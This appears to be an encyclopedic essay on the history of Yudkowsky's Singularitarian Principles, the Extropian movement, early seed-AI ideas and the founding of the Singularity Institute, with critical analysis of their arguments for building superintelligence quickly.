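# Yudkowsky's Singularitarian Principles and the Early Singularity Institute

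## Where did the word "Singularitarian" come from?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's online document *The Singularitarian Principles*, dated 1 January 2000, defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology, and who works to that end. Seven months later, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. The Principles therefore record what one founder of an early AI safety organisation believed around the time of its founding, when he still wanted superintelligence (a mind far beyond any human one) to arrive as soon as possible.

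A transhumanist who went by the name Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991, with a milder meaning than Yudkowsky later gave it. Both meanings depend on an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and both developed among a small group of technological optimists who called themselves Extropians.

### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote novels. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces in part, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world would pass beyond human understanding. Vinge had met this problem as a novelist. Writers who set a story a century ahead have to extrapolate from present technology,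 which soon leads them to minds they cannot imagine. Vinge wrote that an author needs a nuclear war in between to keep such a future intelligible.

This version of the idea is a claim about the limits of prediction. Yudkowsky, who first met the word in one of Vinge's books, called it the Event Horizon and supported it with examples from history. He argued that a hunter-gatherer could not have predicted Socrates, and Socrates could not have predicted the 1800s, so people today have little reason to trust their own picture of what smarter minds will do. The examples show that earlier observers missed nearly everything important, but this is a weaker conclusion than Vinge's, because people can understand something when they encounter it even if they failed to foresee it.

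Ten years after the *Omni* piece, Vinge (1993) presented *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also asked whether anyone could avoid this or, failing that, guide it.

Yudkowsky used "Singularity" to mean the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence and whatever follows from it. The glossary that the philosopher Max More (2001) compiled for the Extropians instead defines it as a point or short period of enormously accelerated development, beyond which nobody can reliably conceive anything. It includes artificial intelligence as only one of several causes, along with nanotechnology (machinery built to molecular precision) and neuroscience.

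### The Extropians

Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to overcome human limits, including ageing, death and the present range of human intelligence. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, presented Extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanism. The name comes from "extropy", a word meant as the opposite of entropy, which T. O. Morrow recalled coining in January 1988 (*Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, 1997). According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, More started the journal *Extropy* in 1988 and co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, and the group's mailing list followed in 1991.

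The Extropians differed from other transhumanists in their politics. One of More's seven principles, Open Society, opposes authoritarian control and favours voluntary exchange, and More held that suppressing bad ideas by coercion is more dangerous than the ideas themselves. A cover story in The Observer (1995) traced some of the Extropians' thinking to Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek, and also reported their T-shirts, special handshake and habit of taking new, upbeat surnames. Max More was born Max O'Connor. Yudkowsky absorbed much of this culture. His message *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which announced a companion document to the Principles, ends with a signature that includes the phrase "Voting for Libertarians".

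The Extropians also liked making up words, and Mark Plus made up many of them. The *Lexicon of Terms*, a later copy of the group's glossary, credits Plus with a word for putting off arrangements to be frozen after death and another for the economics of immortality, both from August 1991. "Singularitarian" dates from the same year. According to the glossary, it originally meant a person who believes the concept of a Singularity, and the definition did not require believers to do anything about it.

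### Yudkowsky's early writings and the seed AI

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he wrote "Staring into the Singularity", an essay on Vinge's idea of the Singularity. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first version to 18 November 1996. In 1998 he wrote "Coding a Transhuman AI", a long technical text on how to build a mind that could improve itself. "Singularity Analysis", also from 1998, grew out of an online colloquium in which Vinge's critics and defenders had argued over his idea.

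In that colloquium, More said he had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive at some point, but he doubted that it would lead directly to something drastically smarter. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised and explained that his attempt to answer it had turned into "Coding a Transhuman AI".

His answer rests on the seed AI, an AI that starts below human level and repeatedly redesigns itself to become more intelligent. The attraction for a programmer is that the first version only has to be just capable of improving its own code, and later versions can continue the process until they reach superintelligence.

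Yudkowsky analysed the process with three quantities. Power is the computing hardware that the program can use. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence is what the program can then do, including rewriting itself. In the short run, power stays constant or has a fixed ceiling. A gain in intelligence lets the program make its own code more efficient, which raises its intelligence again, and the cycle repeats.

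Whether the program keeps improving or stalls depends on how much each gain in intelligence adds to the next. Yudkowsky's argument was qualitative, but a simple series illustrates it. If the first gain is 1 and each gain produces another *r* times as large, the total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + .... When *r* is below 1, the total levels off at 1/(1 − *r*), so an *r* of one half gives a total of twice the first gain. The total grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more. Yudkowsky called a stall a bottleneck, and he called the point at which self-improvement begins to sustain itself the Transcend Point.

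While More's objection placed the bottleneck at human level, Yudkowsky placed it earlier, at the stage where a program has to understand its own architecture. He predicted a halt there, followed by a sharp jump that would quickly pass human level. He did not expect a bottleneck at human level because a program with every human ability would also keep the advantages of a machine. As an example, he imagined Garry Kasparov wondering about a chess move and having a million continuations checked automatically within a fraction of a second. Such a program would also perceive code as directly as people perceive shapes, so it would be a far better programmer than the people who wrote it.

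Yudkowsky also supplied the best argument for More's side. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mean that any mind gets stuck near that level. He replied that a genetically determined process wires human brains without any help from human intelligence, so the human plateau is poor evidence about a mind that can redesign itself. This seems right, but it only removes one reason to expect *r* to be small. It gives no reason to expect *r* to be large, and nobody had a way to measure it. Yudkowsky partly conceded this. He called his claim that architecture was the last bottleneck "just a guess", and wrote more than once that More could be right.

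### The Singularitarian mailing list

By the spring of 1999 Yudkowsky wanted people to work on the Singularity as well as argue about it. On 5 April, in *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians that he had created a separate, restricted mailing list, and he attached its charter. The charter gives the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", and the Timelines chronology repeats 11 March, but March is almost certainly a slip for April. Yudkowsky asked people in his covering message not to post before 11 April, the charter is dated 4 April, and of the two possible launch dates only 11 April fell on a Sunday in 1999.

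According to the charter's opening sentence, Singularitarians aim to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible" through "ultratechnologies", meaning very powerful technologies such as artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. Members were to pool their time, brains, influence and money. Yudkowsky explained that people on the Extropians list kept complaining that it had too little discussion of what to do now, that nobody who talked there had the resources to do anything, and that too many of the posts were poor.

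The rules follow from those complaints. Yudkowsky approved each member personally. His first priority was to create an environment that could attract "Internet tycoons", science fiction authors and AI researchers. He wrote that the movement had plenty of brains but little money, so he would relax the standard of dedication to admit any millionaire with a slight interest. Enthusiasts who could offer only spare time faced the strictest standards of intelligence, manners and relevance. Members had to treat posts as semi-confidential unless the author had marked them public.

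Posts carried subject tags for purposes such as popularising the Singularity, proposing businesses, and pointing out rational errors in other posts. Under the tag for votes, Yudkowsky asked for at least 80 percent support before anyone claimed to speak for Singularitarians in general. He said that he had no authority over other Singularitarians and that controlling the membership did not entitle him to decide who was one.

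The charter barred members from discussing whether a future is desirable in principle, as well as philosophy, ethics and morality. They could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action, or recommend one as worth popularising. Yudkowsky called the excluded questions "entirely legitimate" and referred them back to the Extropians list. The ban was a sensible way to keep the group focused on its work, but it also meant that the people trying hardest to hasten the Singularity could not properly discuss in their own forum whether they should.

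### From believer to activist

The charter already describes Singularitarians as people with projects, so Yudkowsky was using the word in an active sense about nine months before he published the Principles. The Alignment Forum's entry on Singularitarianism quotes a later remark in which he recalled deciding to build a Singularitarian movement, asking Mark Plus for "ownership of the word" and getting it. He gave no date for the exchange.

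Yudkowsky made the change explicit in the Principles. The earlier definition, as he quoted it, covered anyone who "advocates the idea" that advancing technology will bring about a singularity. This is slightly stronger than the Extropian glossary's definition, which required only belief. He then redefined "-arian" to mean an active advocate and "Singularity" to mean the event itself rather than the idea of it. A person now had to act to make the event more likely, whereas spreading the idea had been enough under the old definition.

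An exchange on the Extropians list in September 2000 shows how seriously Yudkowsky took the second change. Singularitarians were considering a vote on "Singularians" as an alternative name, and John Grigg suggested "Eliezerarians". In *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...* (2000), Yudkowsky replied, "This is not a cult". When the novelist Damien Broderick proposed "Vernans", after Vinge, Yudkowsky answered that Singularitarians cared about a physical event in the future, and that his or Vinge's opinions about it mattered only if they happened to be correct.

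The new meaning caught on among the Extropians, and their glossary came to list both senses. Other writers, including Ray Kurzweil, later used the word more loosely, though.

### The versions of the Principles

The Principles went through several forms. In a draft numbered 0.1, Yudkowsky tried to define "Singularitarian" exactly. He wanted every principle to be an absolute test that would apply even to a Singularitarian AI, but to meet that standard he had to hedge most of them until they "ceased to be interesting". He kept the four that survived as definitional principles, which are part of the word's meaning. The others became descriptive principles, which are typical of Singularitarians but which a Singularitarian may reject.

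Version 1.0 of the Principles followed on 1 January 2000. Yudkowsky wrote a compact edition and an extended one, which he described as a commentary on the compact. On 11 October 2000, he recommended the Principles to another Extropian but said in the same message that they needed revision (Yudkowsky, 2000, *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*). People today usually read the extended edition of version 1.0.2, which he revised on 19 April 2001. It has nine principles, four definitional and five descriptive. Apoliticality is not one of them, although Yudkowsky called the Institute's vision apolitical in a message of January 2002.

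That text is still dated 1 January 2000, but parts of the wording are later. The better evidence for this is its references to Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to have and keep benevolent goals. He wrote that he had once felt sure that a superintelligent mind would be highly ethical, and that the "invention of Friendly AI" had since made things more complicated. He released the first public version of his long treatise *Creating Friendly AI* on 18 April 2001, one day before he revised the Principles. References to the Singularity Institute are weaker evidence, since Yudkowsky was already proposing an institute of that name on the day he published version 1.0. One passage describes its creation as a future event, and so probably dates from before July 2000.

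The surviving text therefore combines passages from different dates. The principle called Independence was in place by September 2000, when Yudkowsky told Grigg to read it. The remarks on Friendly AI most likely date from the April 2001 revision, so they are poor evidence of what he thought on 1 January 2000.

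## What did a Singularitarian commit to?

A Singularitarian had to work towards greater-than-human intelligence, expect it to come from technology, and want it for all of humanity. The five descriptive principles, including a rule against suppressing other people's technologies, were optional.

### Definitions and descriptions

Yudkowsky wanted to define "Singularitarian" because he expected the word to matter in a crisis. In his preface he imagined the last years before the Singularity, with an AI on every personal computer and programmers openly discussing how to set off a runaway growth in intelligence. Everyone who took the prospect seriously would try to influence it, and it would be hard to tell who was a Singularitarian. In his first draft he therefore set tests strict enough to apply to AIs, and only the four definitional principles passed them.

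The definition Yudkowsky kept is permissive. A Singularitarian could want only one particular kind of Singularity, see the Singularity as merely better than the alternatives, or help out of curiosity. An AI would qualify even if it promoted the Singularity only as a temporary step towards some other goal. But he thought someone who accepted none of the nine principles was almost certainly not a Singularitarian. He also admitted that he hoped, to some extent, to shape Singularitarians by shaping the idea.

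Others in the movement treated the document as one man's opinion. Gordon Worley wrote in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* that the Principles were just Yudkowsky's ideas about how Singularitarians should be.

### The four definitional principles

The principle called Singularity concerns what a person expects of the event, and it excludes almost nobody. Yudkowsky included people who expected very fast economic growth to end poverty, people who expected the planet's matter to become computers housing human minds, and people who agreed with Vinge that prediction was pointless. He argued that they should all divide their efforts in about the same way. His argument holds only if they agree on which technology leads to the Singularity and how dangerous it is. Someone counting on economic growth has little reason to fund AI research in particular, and someone who fears that a careless AI would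 kill everyone has a reason for caution that an optimist lacks.

Activism is central to the definition, and Yudkowsky called "act" the key word. He treated it as a matter of degree. Someone who helps when an opportunity happens to come up scores 25 percent, someone who looks for opportunities scores 50 percent, and someone who makes full-scale plans and creates opportunities scores 80 percent, the highest level he described. Because planning takes talent as well as will, he also allowed people to be measured by the level of dedication that usually leads to such activity. This could include the many sympathisers whose activism consisted of waiting for something to do, but dedication is much harder for outsiders to observe than action.

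According to *Singularitarianism*, a LessWrong wiki entry by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, other writers began using the word more loosely, and Yudkowsky then suggested, perhaps as a joke, that people who kept the activist meaning call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

Under the principle of Ultratechnology, a Singularitarian has to regard the Singularity as a natural event that people bring about by technical means. Yudkowsky's test for telling technology from magic was whether you press a button or chant a spell. Greater-than-human intelligence has to involve an improvement in hardware, as it would with artificial intelligence or a direct brain-computer link, so a brilliant new philosophy of life would not count.

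Religious people could still join. Someone who believed the Singularity would trigger Armageddon could say so if they kept the two terms separate and kept the belief out of the engineering. Yudkowsky wanted anyone who sought Armageddon for its own sake to call themselves an Armageddonist. He was strict about this because he expected "a lot of loonies" to turn up once the movement went public, and he feared they would distort the word or take it over.

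In the same principle, Yudkowsky distinguished the Singularity from destiny, which he defined as something that happens regardless of what anyone does. His followers did not always keep to this distinction. Worley wrote that Singularitarians considered the Singularity inevitable and therefore concentrated on making it safe.

Yudkowsky illustrated globalism, the subtlest of the four, with a woman who expects the first person uploaded (copied into a computer as a working mind) to gain control of everything and exclude the rest of humanity. She wants to be that person. If she succeeds, she will have caused a Singularity, because a greater-than-human intelligence will exist. But Yudkowsky called her a posthumanist rather than a Singularitarian, because she would consider the same event a failure if somebody else brought it about.

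Yudkowsky allowed a Singularitarian to have selfish motives, and compared the case with libertarianism. A libertarian advocates liberty for everyone, whether from moral principle, for personal advantage or on an astrologer's advice. A person who wants liberty only for himself could just as well support a dictatorship. In the same way, a Singularitarian could be "in it for the godhood" if she believed that godhood was available to everyone else too. She could even believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity, as long as she expected it to kill her too.

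The analogy explains why motives do not matter, but it makes Globalism look more generous than it is. Libertarians promise other people liberty, whereas Yudkowsky asked Singularitarians only to share whatever fate they expected for the majority. He also gave a weaker test for people who thought the first group to build an AI would control the universe. They had to be willing to let a fellow Singularitarian build it. Someone could pass that test and still expect most of humanity to lose everything. Yudkowsky thought this outcome unlikely because forces on this scale, like a tidal wave, would not distinguish between individual humans. He put Globalism into the definition because he feared that people with private ambitions would hijack the idea, and that critics would then be correct to call them Nazis.

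### Apotheosis, Intelligence and Independence

Solidarity, one of the descriptive principles, contains Yudkowsky's case for reaching the Singularity quickly. Apotheosis is the hope that the Singularity will bring endless life and growth to every human being. Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and that he could face this and every other kind of misery because he was working to end it all permanently. He insisted that Apotheosis was a hope and "not a promise", since superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of humanity.

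Under "Intelligence," Yudkowsky argued that people should defer to better thinking, including thinking that nobody has done yet. He reasoned that anyone who uses a sophisticated argument admits that people who lived before its invention would have got the question wrong. He inferred that he was probably missing arguments just as deep as the ones he knew, and called this his ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian. The argument is a good reason to distrust one's present opinions, but it does not show that a smarter mind would use its better arguments for purposes humans would endorse.

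Independence means treating the Singularity as a personal goal. If every other Singularitarian died in a "tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on alone. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill to write an AI. Alice gives Bob a million dollars and Bob hires Carol. According to Yudkowsky, Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each is using the others to pursue a goal of their own. He found this admirably egalitarian but said it remained to be seen how well it would work in practice.

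The doubt was justified. Even if nobody feels grateful to Alice or defers to her, she still has power over the project because she can stop paying. Yudkowsky was in a similar position. He denied that he, Vinge, the Institute or any other human institution had any authority over Singularitarians that they hadn't granted voluntarily. In the September 2000 message telling John Grigg that the movement was not a cult, he added that people cared what he thought only because "we're walking in the same direction". But he had written the movement's principles, and he personally decided who could join its mailing list.

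### Nonsuppression

Nonsuppression is the descriptive principle with the clearest practical consequences. Yudkowsky believed that developing nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a short, planetwide war, and he wanted AI to arrive first. Yet he refused to campaign to delay nanotechnology, the obvious way to gain time, and publicly opposed banning or regulating it, for four reasons.

One reason was that technologists needed to leave each other alone. For every person who thinks that AI will save the world and nanotechnology will destroy it, there is probably another who thinks the reverse. Yudkowsky described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking regardless of what the other does, but both are worse off if both attack than if neither does. If the two camps sabotaged each other, less far-sighted organisations would develop the technologies instead.

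He also argued that a ban would not work, because if the Western democracies stopped research on nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would continue it. He compared this to nuclear weapons, where refusing to develop the bomb could have let Hitler or later Stalin win. He was still "fully in favor" of stopping dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed.

Yudkowsky also warned that fear of one technology would spread to others. A politician persuaded to regulate nanotechnology would soon see a case for regulating AI and brain implants too. He predicted that a campaign for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would end in a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill".

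His last reason was ethical. He thought people cannot trust themselves to know which technologies the future requires, and he could not rule out that building AI hardware would take nanotechnology research. He compared suppression to steering a car by shooting out its tyres.

The one exception Yudkowsky allowed was that a Singularitarian could directly oppose any project that deliberately moved against them or their technology. He compared this with the position of anarcho-capitalists, who want private arrangements to replace the state and reject only the first use of force. Persuasion was always acceptable, because he counted an act as suppression only if it involved coercion or an attempt to crush competitors instead of converting them.

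The argument about rogue developers is the strongest of the four, though it depends on a worldwide ban being impossible. The prisoner's dilemma argument is less convincing, because mutual restraint lets both technologies go ahead and each camp believes that one of them will destroy the world. Neither camp therefore has an obvious reason to prefer restraint. Yudkowsky could accept the bargain because he hoped that AI would be developed first. Human fallibility is as good a reason to hesitate before building a dangerous technology as before banning one. Yudkowsky later changed his mind and supported a ban on building superintelligence.

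### Hughes and the "techno-Rapture"

In January 2002 the movement faced a critic from within transhumanism, James Hughes. He taught public policy at Trinity College in Hartford and sat on the executive committee of the World Transhumanist Association, whose members held a wider range of political views than the Extropians. On 6 January, Hughes (2002) invited the Extropians to comment on his essay *The Politics of Transhumanism*, which urged transhumanists to give up anarcho-capitalism and to use government to make new technologies safe and fairly distributed.

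In one passage, Hughes called the Singularity a "techno-Rapture", after the belief of some Christians that God will take the faithful up to heaven before the world's final troubles. He thought the idea appealed to alienated technology enthusiasts with little power, and to libertarians in particular because the Singularity would arrive without any collective action. In his account, it would raise up an elite that understood technology and most likely wipe out everybody else. He also claimed that believers dismissed the dangers of new technologies.

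Yudkowsky replied less than two hours later. He answered the charge of religious longing by saying that Singularitarians had given technical reasons for their beliefs and that a critic had to address those first. People had dreamed of flight long before it was possible, he argued, and stories about winged angels did not stop the Wright brothers from flying. On collective action, he asked what Hughes thought people were doing at the Singularity Institute, "knitting sweaters?" He denied that Singularitarians ignored danger, and recalled that he had probably been the most worried person on the list in an earlier debate about runaway nanomachines.

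Yudkowsky answered the charge of elitism by pointing to the Principles, *Creating Friendly AI* and the reasons most Singularitarians gave for taking part. He could think of only two people, one of them D. den Otter, who had openly hoped to save themselves by keeping ahead of everyone else. He wrote that such people soon ended up on the margins because they had no interest in working with a group.

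Hughes conceded part of this. In a reply that Yudkowsky quoted the next day, Hughes said he wished he had paid more attention to the Institute's good work. He admitted that he had millennial longings himself and saw no shame in them. He said some believers wait for the world to end and the elect to be saved, while others think they must build the better world themselves, and he placed Yudkowsky in the second group. Yudkowsky refused the compliment, saying he rejected appeals to millennial tradition as harmful whenever they appeared on his mailing list. On 8 January Yudkowsky, who also sat on the association's executive committee, wrote that he would not stay if its position papers began to describe the Singularity as "passivist millennialism".

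In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the revised essay that appeared in March, Hughes (2002) now accepted that, among millenarian movements, belief in the Singularity was "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument". He kept the comparison with the Rapture and the claim about collective action. To support the charge of elitism, he quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec's statement that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

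Moravec's remark is good evidence that some transhumanists thought this way, but poor evidence about Singularitarians in Yudkowsky's sense, since Globalism was a condition of being one. Yudkowsky was also right that an idea's emotional appeal does not make it false. His joke about sweaters is a weaker reply, because it shows that the Institute's staff were working, whereas Hughes wanted a broad public to act through democratic government. *The Politics of Transhumanism* closes by calling for publicly accountable regulation instead of assurances that everything will work itself out in the Singularity. Hughes accepted that regulation would slow innovation in the short term, but argued that it would help in the long term by winning public trust. Yudkowsky's principle of Nonsuppression points the other way, so the two men had a real disagreement about policy.

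### Was the programme apolitical?

Hughes had also remarked that he found no explicit political viewpoint in the Institute's work. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote on 7 January that its position was about as apolitical as a position could be. He said the Institute prescribed no ideal form of political organisation, because "human politics are a temporary means to a transhuman end", and transhumans would decide for themselves how to organise their societies.

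Nonsuppression is compatible with being "apolitical" in the sense of having no preferred form of government. A democracy or a monarchy could equally well leave researchers alone, even though Yudkowsky borrowed the principle's logic from anarcho-capitalism and traced the movement's ancestry to it. But "apolitical" does not fit if it means having no policy aims. Yudkowsky opposed laws against nanotechnology and favoured action to stop dangerous weapons from spreading, and his *Plan to Singularity* discussed legislation.

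Yudkowsky's attitude is clearer in a message of 27 February 2002, where he wrote that social and political goals did not necessarily have zero value, but that people found it very easy to spend too much effort on them. He wanted resources to go to the technical side of the Singularity, which he considered more neglected. This is a judgement about priorities, and someone with strong political opinions could share it.

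Even the claim to have no view on forms of government needs some qualification. In May 2003 Yudkowsky told a critic that democracy has "known bugs", which would be fatal in Singularity scenarios. He wrote that Congress could not understand how little it knew. He had a view on who should not be in charge of the transition, though he was not proposing another system of government.

In their exchange, Hughes argued that transhumanism has little political content of its own, and that a Nazi could therefore be a transhumanist. Yudkowsky replied that the Nazis claimed to be supermen already and wanted to protect an imagined racial ideal, while transhumanists wanted to create something better and offer it to everyone. His reply relies on a commitment to share the benefits with all of humanity, which is a political value by most standards.

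In 2007, Dale Carrico, who wrote a blog about technology and democracy, made a more general criticism of claims to stand above politics. Funding, regulation, social struggle and luck all affect which technologies arrive and what they do, so the outcome could always have been different. Carrico argued that people who present their preferred outcome as purely technical remove it from public dispute, which is itself a political act. He allowed that any political camp could do this but thought it mostly helped conservatives and elites, because democracy depends on the people affected being able to contest the result. His targets included Singularitarians, whom he mocked as "triumphalist" in *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007). In the same piece, he mentioned recent exchanges with Yudkowsky, whom he called a "would-be Singularitarian guru".

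Carrico's main point applies to the statement of January 2002. Yudkowsky left transhumans free to choose their own institutions, but somebody first had to decide whether to create transhumans. The principle of globalism required Singularitarians to share the outcome with everyone, yet none of the nine principles gave the rest of humanity a say in whether to create transhumans. The charge of helping conservatives is harder to support. Yudkowsky wanted to overturn nearly every arrangement, including death, and the Institute in 2002 had little power or wealth to protect.

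## Why did the early Singularity Institute want superintelligence as fast as possible?

Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology to kill most of humanity, perhaps within ten years, and he wanted a superintelligence built first to prevent it. He also believed such a mind would probably be ethical, so creating it quickly seemed much less dangerous than waiting. He made this argument in the Principles, under Solidarity, and worked out a schedule in a companion document. After he and two others founded the Institute in July 2000, he kept the aim but dropped most of the schedule.

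### The argument in Solidarity

In his principle of Solidarity, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's best chance of survival lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible". He started from the premise that no species can keep minds like ours forever. If humanity lasted another thousand years, he argued, somebody would build an AI or enhance a human brain, whatever safeguards existed. Given a million years, evolution would produce a superintelligence anyway.

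He supported this with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations when the universe seems to have had plenty of time to produce them. He argued that if species could spread through space with human-level minds, one would already have filled the universe, Earth included. So something must happen to all of them, even those far more disciplined than humans. But he admitted he could think of no outcome, from a complete Singularity to a complete failure, that was consistent with our seeing no one. Surviving superintelligences ought to be visible too, so the paradox gives no reason to think a Singularity is safer.

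Yudkowsky thought that somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. He preferred the superintelligence because intelligence can have a conscience, and so "we can rely on it not being blindly destructive". This inference is rather hasty, because a mind that can have a conscience may not have one, and it could also destroy humanity deliberately.

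Yudkowsky saw no point in delay, since a later generation would face the same choice and many people then alive would die of old age in the meantime. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. He added that any long delay would require coercion and drive the work into secrecy, the same objection he made to banning nanotechnology.

Delay would make sense, however, if a later generation could build a superintelligence even slightly more safely. Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day comes to roughly 55 million a year, just under 1 percent of the six billion people then alive. Suppose that a superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths. If the risk of war stayed the same, a year's delay would still save more of the six billion people than it lost, as long as it cut the risk of the superintelligence killing everyone by one percentage point. Yudkowsky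 did not think the risk of war would stay the same, so his case for speed depends heavily on his forecast about weapons.

Yudkowsky also considered what to do if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, Singularitarians included. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity" and thought that all of humanity might still share it as a goal, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He found it much less attractive than Apotheosis, his hope of endless life and growth for everyone, and recommended thinking about it openly to make it less frightening. His comparison assumes that whatever replaced humanity would be better, which extermination alone doesn't guarantee.

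### Would a superintelligence be ethical?

Yudkowsky could assume this because he was at first certain that a superintelligent mind would be highly ethical, and that its ethics would take the form of kindness and love. In the revised text of April 2001, he labelled the belief about ethics "probably true" and the belief about kindness "unknown".

The argument for speed depends on the belief that a superintelligence would be ethical. If it would also be kind, people should build one quickly and need not worry much about its goals. But an ethical superintelligence that was not kind in any human sense might kill everyone for a good reason. Yudkowsky was prepared to accept this. He suggested that the superintelligences might be right, and that humans who became intelligent enough to understand the issues would agree and commit suicide.

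If it would be neither, building one quickly is dangerous. Yudkowsky came close to this thought when he listed ways Apotheosis could fail. The most common was that superintelligences would serve goals in which humans had no intrinsic meaning, and would break people up for spare atoms. But he seems to have imagined that all superintelligences would arrive at much the same goals, whatever their makers had done. In that passage, he did not discuss a mind that kept a bad goal its programmers had given it by mistake.

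Yudkowsky gave up the premise in 2002. In the April 2001 version of the Singularitarian Principles, he already doubted it in the "Apotheosis" section but still asked for the greatest possible speed in the "Solidarity" section.

### The Plan to Singularity

On 1 January 2000, the day he published the Principles, Yudkowsky also announced a plan for carrying them out. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology.

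Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the then-current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, and expected AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. AI therefore had to arrive ten years early to come before nanotechnology. He thought this was possible because AI was easy to invest in, but he thought uploading was too far behind to catch up.

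Yudkowsky's estimates were guesses, based partly on forecasts by others such as K. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology. He admitted that he found it hard to picture exactly how nanotechnology would lead to war. He expected one mainly because he thought nanotechnological weapons would lack the built-in limitations that make nuclear weapons unlikely to be used. Neither the weapons nor superintelligence had arrived by the end of 2010.

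The Plan includes a method for choosing between actions, which is to multiply the value of each possible future by its probability under a given action, add the results, and choose the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 30 percent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 percent chance of leading to the Singularity. Another has a 20 percent chance of leading to war and a 45 percent chance of leading to the Singularity. He assigned no values, but if the Singularity is worth 100 points and everything else is worth nothing, the first action scores 50 and the second 45.

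The ranking can change if a Singularity can also go badly. If three quarters of Singularities turn out well under the first action and nine tenths under the second, the scores become 37.5 and 40.5. Yudkowsky left out this distinction between good and bad Singularities. He wrote, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all", about the kind of Singularity people got. He defined success as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step, without any condition on its goals. He added that billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure.

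The practical part of the Plan starts with ordinary software, because Yudkowsky thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. Volunteers would first develop Flare, a programming language in which programs and data would both use XML, a standard format for labelled data. Flare wasn't strictly necessary at the beginning, but it was easier to build and explain than an AI, so it would attract programmers and give the movement some credibility.

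Meanwhile, Yudkowsky would design Aicore, an open-source framework for AI that anyone could use and improve. Programmers would add modules for particular subjects, such as cash flow or chess, and the framework would supply general abilities such as planning and prediction. He wanted its first commercial use to be helping people write and debug software. If it cut companies' costs, they would adopt it and pay for improvements, and an industry would grow around it as one had around Linux. A nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would fund the early prototype and eventually the seed AI, which would run on rented supercomputers.

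Yudkowsky called his development times "wild guesses". He allowed about four years for Aicore to gain a substantial number of users and six more for everything else. The work could start with about $100,000, and $300,000 would keep it going for three years. He thought that with $100 million to $1 billion, the Institute should definitely reach the Singularity and might even beat the deadline. He planned to resist any regulation of AI and, if that failed, to evade it by moving the project abroad or underground.

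Yudkowsky thought that if nanotechnology came first, the priority would be to keep some part of humanity alive, most likely in a space station. He also suggested designing a cruder seed AI in advance, which could make up for its lack of intelligence with the enormous computing power nanotechnology would provide.

### The founding of the Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. Timelines gives the date as 27 July, but it appears elsewhere as 22 July. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* names the same three founders. Yudkowsky had said in the Plan that he was extremely reluctant to be a founder, because he lacked the personality for it and saw Aicore as his main task. By September he was signing his messages as a research fellow and Brian Atkins as director.

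On 1 September, according to Timelines, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the Plan obsolete. He had published a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" in May, and now believed that a seed AI might take far fewer resources than he had expected. A private research team would build it in three stages. The Institute no longer planned to develop it as open source, and might not need an AI industry. Yudkowsky kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI turned out to be harder than he thought.

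The Institute did not abandon Flare straight away. It formally launched the language in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin, and cancelled it in 2003.

The change of method made the goal seem closer, and Yudkowsky was as impatient as before. In September 2000, someone on the Extropians list asked whether the purpose was to "exercise a belief system". In a reply that Atkins quoted, Yudkowsky wrote, "We're here to build the superintelligence", and added that "time is valuable".

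The Institute's official statements were just as direct. On its tax form, the Form 990, it gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", wording that Timelines assigns to the years 2000 to 2006. Organisations file this form after the year it covers, so the wording may not date from the founding. On 8 April 2001 the Institute began to accept tax-deductible donations. Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, told the Extropians that the world had moved "just a little closer to the horizon".

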